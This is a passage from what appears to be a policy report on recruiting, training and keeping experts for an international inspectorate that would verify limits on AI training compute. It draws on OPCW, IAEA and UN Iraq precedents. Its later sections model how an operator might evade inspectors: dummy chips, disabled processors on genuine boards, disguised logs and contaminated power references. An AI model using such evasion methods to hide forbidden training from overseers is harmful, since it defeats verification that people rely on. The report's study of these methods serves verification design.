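The State Department has also lost staff, laying off more than 1,300 people in the United States in July 2025 as part of a reorganisation that merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. That total covers the whole department, so it does not show how many arms control specialists left. Asia Society considers the arms control bureau the natural home for the arms control side of an AI dialogue with China. But neither the United States nor China put its arms control officials in charge of its delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva, so those officials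 have had little chance to learn about AI.

### Who works for governments now

A government building a verification team would probably start with the institute that tests AI models for it. The table compares the main Western institutes. The American headcount is an inference, and the British pay range and the European figures come from 2024 and 2025. None of the three institutes publishes a count of people who could verify the use of compute.

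| Institute | Staff | Annual budget | Pay for technical staff | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, formerly CAISI | About 30 to 45 | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | US citizens |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About £66 million | About £65,000 to £145,000 | Almost all nationalities for technical jobs |
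| EU AI Office | Over 125, including lawyers and policy staff | No separate figure | From about €4,000 a month before allowances | EU citizens |

CAISI has an estimated staff of about 30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the British institute at roughly 100 employees. Both estimates may be too low, because the British institute claims over 100 technical staff alone. As a rough check, the think tank IFP estimates that each CAISI employee would cost about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else.

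Published comparisons of the two budgets differ because some include the loan, which is spread over two years. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at £66 million, or about $88 million. That is almost six times CAISI's funding including the loan, and nearly nine times its regular appropriation.

IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has already asked of it. On IFP's assumptions about salaries, computing and contracts, that would pay for about 185 people. CAISI would then be much larger, but it would still have only slightly more staff than the number of engineers the compute inspectorate needs, and CAISI's staff would have other work to do. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, which would pay for fewer than 60 people and is close to what IFP considers the minimum for a useful institute.

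The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI in April, and the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting director, three weeks after becoming director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks.

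Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) shows that it still had not done so by November. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and more staff had left. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, which would be 7% to 10% of an institute of 30 to 45 people. The move could give them more influence, but it would take experienced people away from testing.

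New recruits aren't replacing them. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. According to the page, staff test models for cyber and biological risks, study the security of AI agents, assess foreign systems and write guidelines. No team has the job of tracking chips or checking what a data centre has computed, so even a CAISSI expert would have a lot to learn before inspecting a data centre.

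Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead a research team at OpenAI. But the British institute has produced more visible results. OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several weaknesses in models released this year, and credited CAISI with none. The difference in size may be one reason, but the administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing, so the comparison may understate what its staff found.

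Britain's AI Security Institute has lost senior people too. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes Geoffrey Irving as the institute's former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. A job board run for the institute had eight listings, including one inviting expressions of interest in the research director role.

Even a rough count of the people who test AI models in China is difficult. According to Asia Society, the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) include Tsinghua University's governance institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies with links to the industry ministry. Some of these institutes also build models, so their total staff would greatly overstate the number of testers. The Shanghai laboratory has published a framework for managing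 frontier AI risks, which suggests it has some expertise in testing. But Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with AI companies as CAISI's do, or that they have the security-service connections needed to test models in classified conditions.

China probably has plenty of engineers who could learn the work, since its companies train large models and design AI processors. It is short of people who have thought about using these skills to check compliance with a treaty, but that may be easier to fix than a shortage of engineers.

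### What narrows the pool

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, without citing sources, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The range for inspectors looks about right. Both organisations use the United Nations salary scale, and at the grades where the IAEA usually hires inspectors, the salary in Vienna is around $100,000, including the cost-of-living supplement. Most inspectors pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is a little smaller than the gap in salaries.

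The engineers' pay is harder to check because much of it comes as shares. In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised salaries of about $300,000 to more than $500,000, before shares, for research engineers in California, so $500,000 in total is quite plausible for a senior engineer. The $3 million figure depends on what the company is worth, and probably describes a small number of sought-after people rather than the typical engineer an inspectorate would need.

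Raising the pay of 150 engineers from $130,000 to $500,000 would cost about $55 million a year, less than the price of one F-35 fighter. Raising it to $3 million would cost about $430 million a year. Large governments could easily afford the first amount, and could afford the second if they considered the agreement important enough. The main obstacle is their own pay rules. The ordinary US federal scale ends at about $195,000 in Washington, although IFP says CAISI can pay senior researchers more under special rules. An international inspectorate would also find it hard to pay a 30-year-old engineer five times as much as the team leader.

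Pay isn't the only factor, since some people already accept the lower salaries. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, chose the British institute over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. Nationality rules also matter. The British institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, whereas CAISI could not hire a British engineer to do the same work.

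A citizenship rule excludes much of the American AI workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those with foreign degrees have presumably become citizens since, so the rule does not exclude all of them. Researchers who grew up in China could be especially useful in an agreement with China, because they can read the logs and talk to the staff. But American security officials would probably find them hardest to clear, and China might not want them as inspectors either.

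Even qualified people may have to wait years for security clearance. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that mid-level British clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. An international inspectorate might not require national clearances, because its staff would not normally need access to one country's secrets. However, states can refuse individual inspectors under nuclear inspection agreements, and they would probably insist on the same right under an AI agreement.

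Conflicts of interest rule out more people, and they are a particular problem in AI. US law forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer with shares in an AI company would usually have to sell them or stay out of decisions about it. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A Chinese company would also object to an inspector who had recently left OpenAI and might go back. An inspectorate could require several years between the two jobs, but by then the engineer's knowledge of training methods would be out of date. Burns's removal shows that people can also lose a job for political reasons because of where they used to work.

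Each of these conditions shrinks the pool further. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 engineers with experience of the largest training runs work in the United States. If half are citizens, 1,000 remain. If 80% of those could pass the security and conflict-of-interest checks, 800 remain, and if one in twenty of them would take a government job, the United States could recruit 40. An international body with no citizenship rule could recruit from all 3,000 and would get 120 on the same assumptions. These numbers are all guesses, but they show how a field with thousands of experts could still fail to fill 150 posts. They also suggest that willingness to take the job matters more than the checks, because doubling it to one in ten would double the number of recruits, while having everyone pass the checks would add only a quarter.

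### What smaller states can field

Most states have no institute that tests frontier models. The Indian Express lists Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries that have formed institutes similar to Britain's, several of them large and rich. Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual spending. A small state with ten suitable engineers would struggle to lend even two to an international inspectorate.

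A small state could still meet its own obligations. Suppose it has five large data centres, and inspectors visit each one four times a year for five days. Having two officials escort every team would take 200 person-days a year, or about one full-time job. The state would need a few more people to prepare declarations and check them against purchase records. Customs officers and auditors could do much of that work, with some help from the companies that own the data centres.

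Judging other countries' behaviour is much harder. When inspectors disagree with an operator about three days of suspicious power readings, a government without its own experts has to trust the inspectorate or an ally. This gives the United States and China considerable influence over how other states interpret the evidence.

Small states have sometimes gained influence in arms control by specialising. Norway's NORSAR institute has helped detect nuclear tests since the late 1960s, and Finland's VERIFIN laboratory became an authority on analysing chemical weapons. For AI, the Netherlands could specialise in chip-making equipment, because ASML is based there, and Singapore could specialise in shipping records. Workload verification would be a harder specialty to develop, because engineers learn about large training runs by working with expensive computers and software that companies keep secret,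 whereas a seismologist in Norway can study waves from an explosion anywhere in the world.

### Which tasks the shortage affects

Only about 150 of the roughly 500 staff in the case described above need a background in frontier AI. Nuclear inspectors, customs officers and data-centre technicians already have most of the skills the other jobs require.

Pay is less of an obstacle for these jobs too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American network architect earned about $130,000 before tax in 2024, and the median information security analyst about $125,000. Both figures fall within the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors. The median computer hardware engineer earned about $155,000, which is more than an inspector earns but far less than $500,000. If states agreed only to limit the number of chips at declared sites, they could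 probably staff the inspections without much trouble.

The shortage would therefore affect workload verification most. This is a narrower problem than a general lack of experts, but still serious, because counting chips alone would not reveal the 56-hour forbidden run. States that cannot find people to interpret logs and power readings might have to choose an agreement with simpler rules, such as keeping certain chips switched off.

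Hardware security specialists are the other group likely to be in short supply. The Berkeley participants warned that it is easy to underestimate how good the great powers are at breaking into computer systems, and only a few specialists can judge whether a network tap would survive such an attack. An inspectorate would need fewer of these specialists than training engineers, because one team can design a device that inspectors install at hundreds of sites, though each side would still want its own team to check the design.

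Even common skills can be scarce in combination. The United States has many data-centre technicians, many Mandarin speakers and many people with security clearance. It may have very few people who meet all three requirements and would spend months of every year at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An inspection team can split these requirements among its members by sending an interpreter with the technician, but this makes the team larger and gives the host state another person to object to.

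## How do inspection bodies recruit, train and keep experts?

International inspectorates mostly hire people in mid-career, train them for a few months and lose many of them after about seven years. They can manage this because national laboratories keep much of the deeper expertise. A compute inspectorate would have no such laboratories to rely on at first, and it would compete with AI companies for engineers.

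### Recruitment and training

An OPCW inspector needs at least five years of relevant work and an advanced degree, or seven years and a first degree. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy notice that closed in February 2026, covers analytical chemists, chemical engineers, munitions specialists and paramedics. Munitions specialists can qualify with certified military or police training and 11 years' experience instead of a degree. A similar rule would also suit experienced data-centre technicians. All candidates have to pass a fitness test because inspectors may have to work in a sealed protective suit. The new inspectors were due to start in August, almost six months after applications closed, on two-year contracts that include six months' probation and pay about $8,700 a month.

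Some countries have few people with the right background, so the OPCW also trains possible applicants. Its Associate Programme takes qualified people, including some from states with little or no chemical industry. A compute inspectorate would need a similar programme if it wanted staff from countries without AI companies.

The IAEA usually gives a new inspector a three-year contract, which it can extend to five years and then seven, and it lets some people stay longer. New inspectors take an introductory course of about three months, which covers the law, measuring nuclear material and examining a plant's accounts, and ends with a practice inspection at a real facility. They then work beside experienced colleagues. The agency also runs a traineeship of about ten months for young graduates from developing countries.

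More than twenty member states run support programmes that develop equipment, hold courses and test new methods for the IAEA. They also pay for "cost-free experts", specialists who work at the agency's headquarters under its direction. These experts give the IAEA skills that it needs for a few years or cannot afford. Rich countries pay for most of them, so those countries have more influence over which tools the agency develops. The experts mostly work on equipment, software and analysis and rarely carry out inspections, which makes the arrangement easier for other states to accept.

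The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna has no permanent inspectors. Its treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because several states that must ratify it haven't. The organisation's preparatory commission runs a monitoring network, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at 337 facilities, and national institutes operate most of the stations. If the treaty enters into force, inspectors will come from a list of people nominated by states and trained by the organisation. Until then, these people keep their jobs as seismologists, geologists or radiation specialists. No more than 40 inspectors would normally be on the ground at once. The commission limits its professional staff to seven years' service, but can make exceptions to keep essential expertise or institutional memory.

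### The OPCW's seven-year limit

Most international organisations give at least some of their staff permanent contracts. The OPCW and the test-ban commission are two of the few exceptions, according to a Japanese study of staff tenure policies published on the Foreign Ministry's website. Both hire people only for fixed terms and cap the total number of years they can serve. According to the study, the cap is meant to keep bureaucracies from becoming bloated and rigid, but it poses some risk to the continuity of their work.

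OPCW member states adopted their limit on how long staff can serve in 1999, two years after the organisation opened. The limit also makes room for inspectors from industry who know current equipment, and regularly frees posts for people from countries with few staff at the organisation. Inspectors have less time to grow close to the companies and officials they deal with, which is one form of capture. But a limit can encourage another form, because someone who must leave in two years has a reason to please possible employers. This would be a serious problem in AI, where the companies under inspection would be the obvious places to look for the next job.

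The tenure limit applies to nearly all the OPCW's professional staff except its language staff, according to Gordon and Ward Neiman's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). International staff have challenged such limits at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal dismissed a case about tenure policy at the OPCW (*ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review*) and a later one at the IAEA (*ILOAT 104th Session Semi Annual Review*). Both reviews are by FICSA, a federation of international staff associations. A new inspectorate could therefore probably impose a limit if it wrote one into its contracts from the start.

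The drawback of the OPCW's seven-year limit on service became obvious in 2023, when 35 inspectors reached it, 21 of them team leaders. With even hiring, an inspectorate of about 100 would lose only about 14 a year. Member states had expected this. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) predicted a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024, partly because the pandemic had cancelled so many inspections that newer staff couldn't gain the experience to be promoted. The limit was therefore only part of the problem, but without it the OPCW could have kept the team leaders until their successors were ready.

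Member states have long made exceptions. In 2011 they let the Director-General extend some contracts beyond seven years "as a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent" (OPCW, 2011), although the decision amended earlier ones from 2003 and 2006. In 2014 they allowed him to rehire former inspectors, and they have renewed that permission four times. The table shows the most recent exceptions, from OPCW (2023), the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) and OPCW (2025).

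| Decision | Who may stay or return | Extra service | Maximum at any time | Review due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Serving staff with excellent records | One year at a time, up to three | 10 posts | 2026 |
| November 2024 | Former inspectors, if nobody else qualified is available | Up to three years, once | 20% of inspector posts | 2026 |
| March 2025 | Former staff, normally after three years away | Another seven years, once | 20 posts | 2027 |

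In 2022 the 20% cap on rehired inspectors was based on the number of inspectors serving. The 2024 decision bases it on the number of authorised posts, including empty ones, so the cap no longer falls when the organisation is short of inspectors. If 80 of 100 posts are filled, the Director-General can now rehire 20 former inspectors instead of 16.

Rehiring staff other than inspectors was the hardest change to agree on. Gordon and Ward Neiman, the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama who led the 2023 talks, found that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes to the tenure limit. Some opposed general rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Nationals of countries that already have many former OPCW staff have the best chance of returning, and they take posts that newcomers from elsewhere might have won. States accepted rehiring sixteen months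 later, but capped it at 20 posts and barred anyone from returning twice.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the seven-year limit "already drives brain drain" and want an AI organisation to learn from it. They give no figures, but the departures in 2023 support the claim. Member states have kept the basic rule, although they admitted in 2023 that it might limit the organisation's ability to do its job. Member states seem to want a way to keep a few dozen valuable people without offering long-term careers to all staff.

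That may become more urgent as the workload grows. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, supported a 2027 budget that returns the OPCW to 241 industry inspections a year, a fifth more than it planned for 2025. The OPCW has also had trouble filling senior posts. It reopened its search for a head of verification this year to attract more candidates, according to its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

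### The arithmetic of turnover

If an inspectorate hires evenly and everyone stays for exactly seven years, one seventh of its staff leave each year. If a new inspector needs two years to become fully effective, two sevenths are still learning at any time. In general:

*share still learning = years needed to learn ÷ average years of service*

The table applies this to the 240 inspectors estimated above for an agreement covering 200 large data centres. It assumes that learning the job takes two years.

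| Average service | Leave each year | Still learning | Fully effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 17 | 34 | 206 |
| 7 years | 34 | 69 | 171 |
| 5 years | 48 | 96 | 144 |
| 3 years | 80 | 160 | 80 |

To have 240 fully effective inspectors under a seven-year limit, the inspectorate would have to employ 336. The real number would be higher, because some people leave early for other jobs and some posts would be vacant. If each of the 34 posts that come free every year stayed empty for six months, 17 would be vacant at any time.

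Hiring is also uneven, especially at the start. A treaty might require all 240 inspectors in its first year, and under a strict seven-year limit they would all leave at the same time. The inspectorate could avoid this by varying the length of the first contracts, so that a seventh of the original staff left after four years, another seventh after five, and so on up to ten. It would have to do this from the start, because extending contracts later usually requires another negotiation among the member states.

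These figures don't account for technical knowledge going out of date, as it does in AI. Suppose an engineer's knowledge of training methods stays current for three years after they leave a company, and learning to inspect takes two years. Without retraining, the engineer has current knowledge and is fully effective as an inspector only in the third year. Under a seven-year limit, one engineer in seven would be in that year.

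Shorter service could work better for these specialists if they had less to learn. An engineer who only interprets logs, while others handle the treaty, the seals and the interviews, might be ready in six months. With three years of service, five sixths of such engineers would be both trained and current. Team leaders need to know the treaty, how earlier disputes ended and which excuses operators tend to give. This knowledge takes years to acquire but stays useful for longer. A single limit for everyone would therefore be a mistake, because it would probably be too long for the engineers and too short for the team leaders.

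### Who employed the inspectors in Iraq

The UN ran two successive inspectorates in Iraq, with different employment rules. The Security Council created the first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), in April 1991, after the Gulf War. UNSCOM's job was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The UN employed only a small core of UNSCOM's staff. Most inspectors were on secondment, meaning that governments lent them to UNSCOM but remained their employers.

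Secondment let UNSCOM get a chemical weapons team into Iraq by June and use weapons designers and missile engineers whom only governments employed. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and their work helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

But Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to listen to Iraqi communications. American officials replied that they had been helping the inspectors find hidden weapons. Later reports said the agencies had also collected military intelligence for the United States without telling UNSCOM's leaders. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

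Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired its staff as UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments. Iraqi oil revenue paid for the commission, so it did not depend on governments' donations. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, ran the commission from 2000. He accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

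Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, and Blix used the time to train people. He kept a core staff in New York and built a reserve roster of specialists who stayed in their ordinary jobs until he called them. Around 300 had trained by the time inspections began in November 2002. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that their replacements lacked experience. UNMOVIC had given up much of UNSCOM's practical knowledge, though it rehired some veterans. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes, and the American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

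Iraq cooperated better in 2002 partly because American troops were gathering nearby, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new employment rules. Independent staff also failed to persuade the United States, which invaded in March 2003 while Blix was asking for more time. But hiring its own people did protect UNMOVIC from the accusation that had ruined UNSCOM. This protection matters most when an inspectorate needs access for many years and the host country is looking for a reason to end it.

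UNSCOM also drew suspicion because it used borrowed equipment. The UN had no spy planes or listening devices, so UNSCOM relied on American ones. A compute inspectorate that borrowed its network taps and analysis software from the United States would invite the same suspicion, even if it hired its own engineers and all of them were honest.

The lesson applies less directly if the United States and China inspect each other, because nobody would expect their inspectors to be neutral. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and staffed it largely with military officers and linguists. Soviet officials knew these inspectors worked for the American government, but accepted them because Soviet inspectors had the same rights in America and the treaty listed what each side could look at. In a compute agreement, the jointly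 examined equipment and secured cluster described earlier would provide equivalent protection.

A larger international inspectorate would need to employ its experts directly, but their home governments could still put pressure on them. An American or Chinese engineer on its payroll would still have family, property and perhaps a future career at home. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by mixing nationalities within each team and requiring two people to handle any sensitive file.

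### National laboratories as stores of expertise

An inspector who leaves the IAEA after seven years may go on to work at a national laboratory. Brookhaven National Laboratory has worked on nuclear safeguards since the late 1960s. It has also housed the office that manages the US support programme for the IAEA since the programme began in 1977. When the IAEA asks for a better camera or a piece of software, the office finds an American laboratory or company to develop it. The office also recruits Americans for jobs at the agency and arranges cost-free experts, whom the US government pays for.

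Experts can move back and forth between the IAEA and laboratories. A physicist can spend five years in Vienna, then return to an American laboratory and spend the next decade improving the instruments that worked poorly in the field. The agency loses an employee but can still draw on that person's knowledge. Laboratories also help train inspectors. Los Alamos teaches IAEA inspectors to measure real plutonium and uranium, which few training centres could keep on the premises.

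Laboratories can also preserve skills for a treaty that doesn't exist yet. In the 1990s, Brookhaven scientists built a system called CIVET for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design. It measured a warhead's gamma rays, compared the measurement with a reference inside a closed computer, and showed the inspector only whether the two matched. The United States and Russia never signed a treaty that used it, but the idea of such an information barrier has survived among specialists. The secured cluster that Baker and colleagues propose for repeating AI computations solves much the same problem.

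Universities can also preserve some expertise after an inspection body closes. In 2013, six years after UNMOVIC closed, the UN needed someone to investigate chemical attacks in Syria. It chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist at Umeå University who had worked for both UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. His team, drawn mostly from the OPCW, confirmed within weeks that rockets had carried sarin into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus.

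National laboratories work for governments, a weakness that employing experts directly was supposed to avoid. The United States can cut Brookhaven's funding or refuse to share a method, and other states may wonder whether the laboratory's instruments do more than they should. The safest arrangement is for several countries to maintain laboratories that can check one another's work. A compute agreement would need at least one such laboratory in the United States and one in China, each able to take apart a network tap and explain its findings to the other.

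The government institutes that test AI models could take on part of this role. Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency out of the network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint testing of models and later trying out data-centre audits. This would give the agency experienced staff from the start. However, the network he describes consists of the United States, its allies and Singapore, without China. Beijing would therefore see an agency staffed from these institutes much as Baghdad saw UNSCOM, as a tool of the United States and its allies.

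### Staffing a compute inspectorate

An inspectorate could combine these arrangements by employing its team leaders, lawyers and interviewers for ten years or more and its 150 or so AI engineers on different terms. All the ways of attracting and keeping those engineers have drawbacks.

**Higher pay** is the simplest option. Raising 150 engineers' pay to $500,000 would cost an estimated $55 million a year, as calculated above, which is 60% of the OPCW's annual budget. Each engineer would also earn more than two and a half times the roughly $191,000 the OPCW offers its head of verification, which would upset other staff. An inspectorate could reduce that resentment by paying part of the money as a bonus at the end of a contract, which would also discourage people from leaving early.

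To recruit engineers, a compute inspectorate would have to convince them that its funding was secure. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its $91 million budget for 2026 and has used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share, and the organisation planned to pause its operational activities in December. A levy could protect a compute inspectorate from such shortfalls, as oil revenue did for UNMOVIC. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI chip sales would raise $100 million, more than the OPCW's annual budget. Chip-makers would oppose the levy, and states would lose a means of controlling the inspectorate.

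**Two-year rotations from industry** would keep knowledge current and require a smaller commitment from engineers, who could treat the job as a period of public service. But keeping 150 posts filled would require 75 recruits a year, compared with about 21 under a seven-year limit. Over ten years, 750 people would serve, a quarter of the roughly 3,000 engineers who, by the estimate above, know the software for the largest training runs.

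Engineers on rotation would also take secrets back to their employers. An engineer from an American company who had spent two years reading Chinese training logs would know a great deal that the company wanted to know. Cooling-off rules, which forbid people to take certain jobs for a set time, would help. If the ban lasted one year and the inspectorate paid each former engineer a full salary of $500,000 during it, the inspectorate would be paying 75 of them at any time, at a cost of $37.5 million a year. A shorter ban would cost less, but some secrets would still be valuable when it ended. A longer ban would deter applicants, because their knowledge of the field would be out of date when they returned. The host state might accept rotation only if the engineers worked in the secured cluster and never saw the code or data, which would make it harder for them to judge an unusual case.

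**A reserve roster** would let the inspectorate use specialists who don't want to leave their jobs permanently. Three hundred specialists each giving 20 days a year would provide 6,000 person-days, a quarter of the field time needed in the 240-inspector case. They could join challenge inspections, give second opinions on disputed logs, or help examine a new type of chip. But reservists need refresher courses, and an AI company might refuse to release its best engineer in the week of a large training run. The company might also have an interest in the inspection's result. Professors and staff at national supercomputing centres would be easier to call on, although fewer of them have worked on the largest runs. Reservists would arrive too late to catch a 56-hour violation in progress, so the inspectorate would still need enough permanent staff for daily monitoring.

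**A standing technical laboratory** would give all these people somewhere to practise. The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in 2023, and OPCW (2024) describes using it for inspector training, laboratory exercises and the tests that outside laboratories must pass. The OPCW also assigns inspectorate staff to organise exercises for rare missions, such as challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. A compute laboratory could run known training and inference jobs, including disguised ones, to test whether inspectors could tell them apart. New staff could then gain experience even when real inspections were few, which the OPCW's junior inspectors could not do during the pandemic.

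Equipping the laboratory with a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, before buildings, networking and electricity, and it would need newer chips every few years. Politics could be a greater obstacle than cost. The laboratory would need the latest American and Chinese processors and staff from both countries, but American export controls are designed to keep the best American chips away from China. The United States would have to grant an exemption, and China would have to let foreign specialists examine chips it was developing to escape those controls. Two national laboratories with a shared test programme might be easier to agree on, but each side would have to trust results from hardware it had never handled.

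Inspectors would need **constant retraining** under any of these arrangements, since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. If all 240 inspectors spent four weeks a year on courses, the inspectorate would lose 4,800 working days, equal to about 22 full-time staff. It would also need teachers who knew the newest chips and training methods, and most of those people work for the companies under inspection. Nvidia could teach inspectors how its next chip normally behaves, and OpenAI or DeepSeek could explain a new training method. But a company teaching inspectors what normal activity looks like could leave out anything it didn't want them to recognise, so the inspectorate would have to use its own machines to test what it had been taught.

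## What happens to verification when staff or skills run short?

An inspectorate with too few people examines fewer chips, and poorly trained inspectors miss some of the violations they come across. A moderate shortage of staff or skills weakens verification less than one might expect. The problem is much worse if nobody on the team can recognise a particular deception, because adding inspectors or visits then makes no difference.

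### Fewer checks and weaker checks

Suppose the operator of the site with 100,000 chips has secretly replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. Inspectors who examine 299 chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy. If half the team is absent and the others examine only 150 chips, the chance falls to about 78%.

Now suppose the whole team is present but less skilled, so that an inspector who looks at a dummy has a one-in-five chance of taking it for a real chip. The 299 checks are then worth about as much as 239 perfect ones, and the detection probability is 91%. If inspectors overlook a share m of the dummies they examine, the sampling formula becomes:

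*P = 1 − (1 − n × (1 − m) / N)^d*

If inspectors examine only 150 of the declared chips and miss one in five of the dummies among them, their chance of finding at least one dummy is about 70%.

A short-staffed inspectorate might instead visit less often. This saves travel, but it gives a violator more time to finish a forbidden run, so the violator needs fewer hidden chips. If inspectors came every six months rather than every three, they would have to look for about 129 missing H100s instead of 257, and examine about 2,300 chips per visit instead of 1,160. Both schedules require roughly 4,600 checks a year. If the inspectorate halved its visits but kept the old sample size, the detection probability would again fall from 95% to about 78%.

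### Errors that inspectors share

The 91% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an inspector who misses one dummy is no more likely to miss the next. Misreading a serial number because of tiredness is an error of this kind, and the team may still catch the next dummy in the sample.

Inspectors who take the same training course can all miss the same violation. For example, an operator might disable the processors but leave them on genuine boards with the correct serial numbers. If the course covered only empty slots and false serial numbers, the inspectors would accept every one of these boards, even if they examined all 100,000.

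Inspectors usually won't know whether their training has such a gap. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the team can't recognise the operator's method, and that otherwise it spots every dummy it examines. The chance of overlooking any particular dummy is still one in five, but examining more dummies can't raise the detection probability above 80%.

| Chips examined | No errors | Independent errors | Shared errors |
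|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 78% | 70% | 62% |
| 299 | 95% | 91% | 76% |
| 460 | 99% | 97% | 79% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80% |

A second team can help if it trained somewhere else. If each team independently has a one-in-five chance of missing the method, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both took the same course, the second team adds almost nothing. This is a good reason to recruit engineers from several companies and countries.

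Shared errors are a particular danger in workload verification because a disguised log can mislead every analyst who reads it in the same way. If an inspectorate copied one of Kimpson's contaminated reference recordings to a thousand power monitors, all the monitors could fail to detect the same hidden training.

Undercover tests can reveal such gaps. In 2015, American news organisations reported that government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening agency employed more than 40,000 screeners at the time, so a staff shortage was probably not the main problem. A compute inspectorate could similarly test its staff by planting dummy chips at a cooperative site.

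### False alarms

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest operator. If they mistake a repaired but genuine chip for a dummy once in every thousand checks, a visit with 299 checks has a 26% chance of producing at least one false report. At 800 such visits a year, more than 200 would produce one. Doubling the number of checks would raise the chance per visit to 45%. If a skilled colleague re-examined each suspect chip and corrected nine in ten mistakes, about 24 of the 800 visits with 299 checks would still end in a false report.

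A false accusation can do serious diplomatic damage even when inspectors eventually clear the accused. In July 1993, the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks before Saudi officials, with American experts present, searched it and found none. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese commentators still bring up the incident. American intelligence made the mistake and the search corrected it, but China could easily react the same way to a false accusation about a data centre.

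False alarms can also make inspectors more cautious. After one embarrassing accusation, the head of an inspectorate might demand stronger evidence before reporting the next, and so miss a real violation. Governments may instead become more demanding. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, which usually means more access. Skilled staff help because they can settle more cases with the access they already have.

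### What happened when Gujarat changed its inspections

The best experimental evidence on inspection comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose pollution board regulates about 20,000 plants. Economists working with the board ran one trial that increased the number of inspections and another that changed private auditors' incentives.

The first trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. According to the research network J-PAL, each plant was certain of a visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three, which averages about three a year. Each team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist, so the inspectors had relevant training. Yet these plants complied only slightly better than plants inspected at the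 usual rate.

Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting explains the weak result. The extra visits went to plants at random, but the board normally concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It normally visited half the plants less than once a year and some of the worst up to ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model of how the board and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the trial's direct finding that doubling the inspections achieved little.

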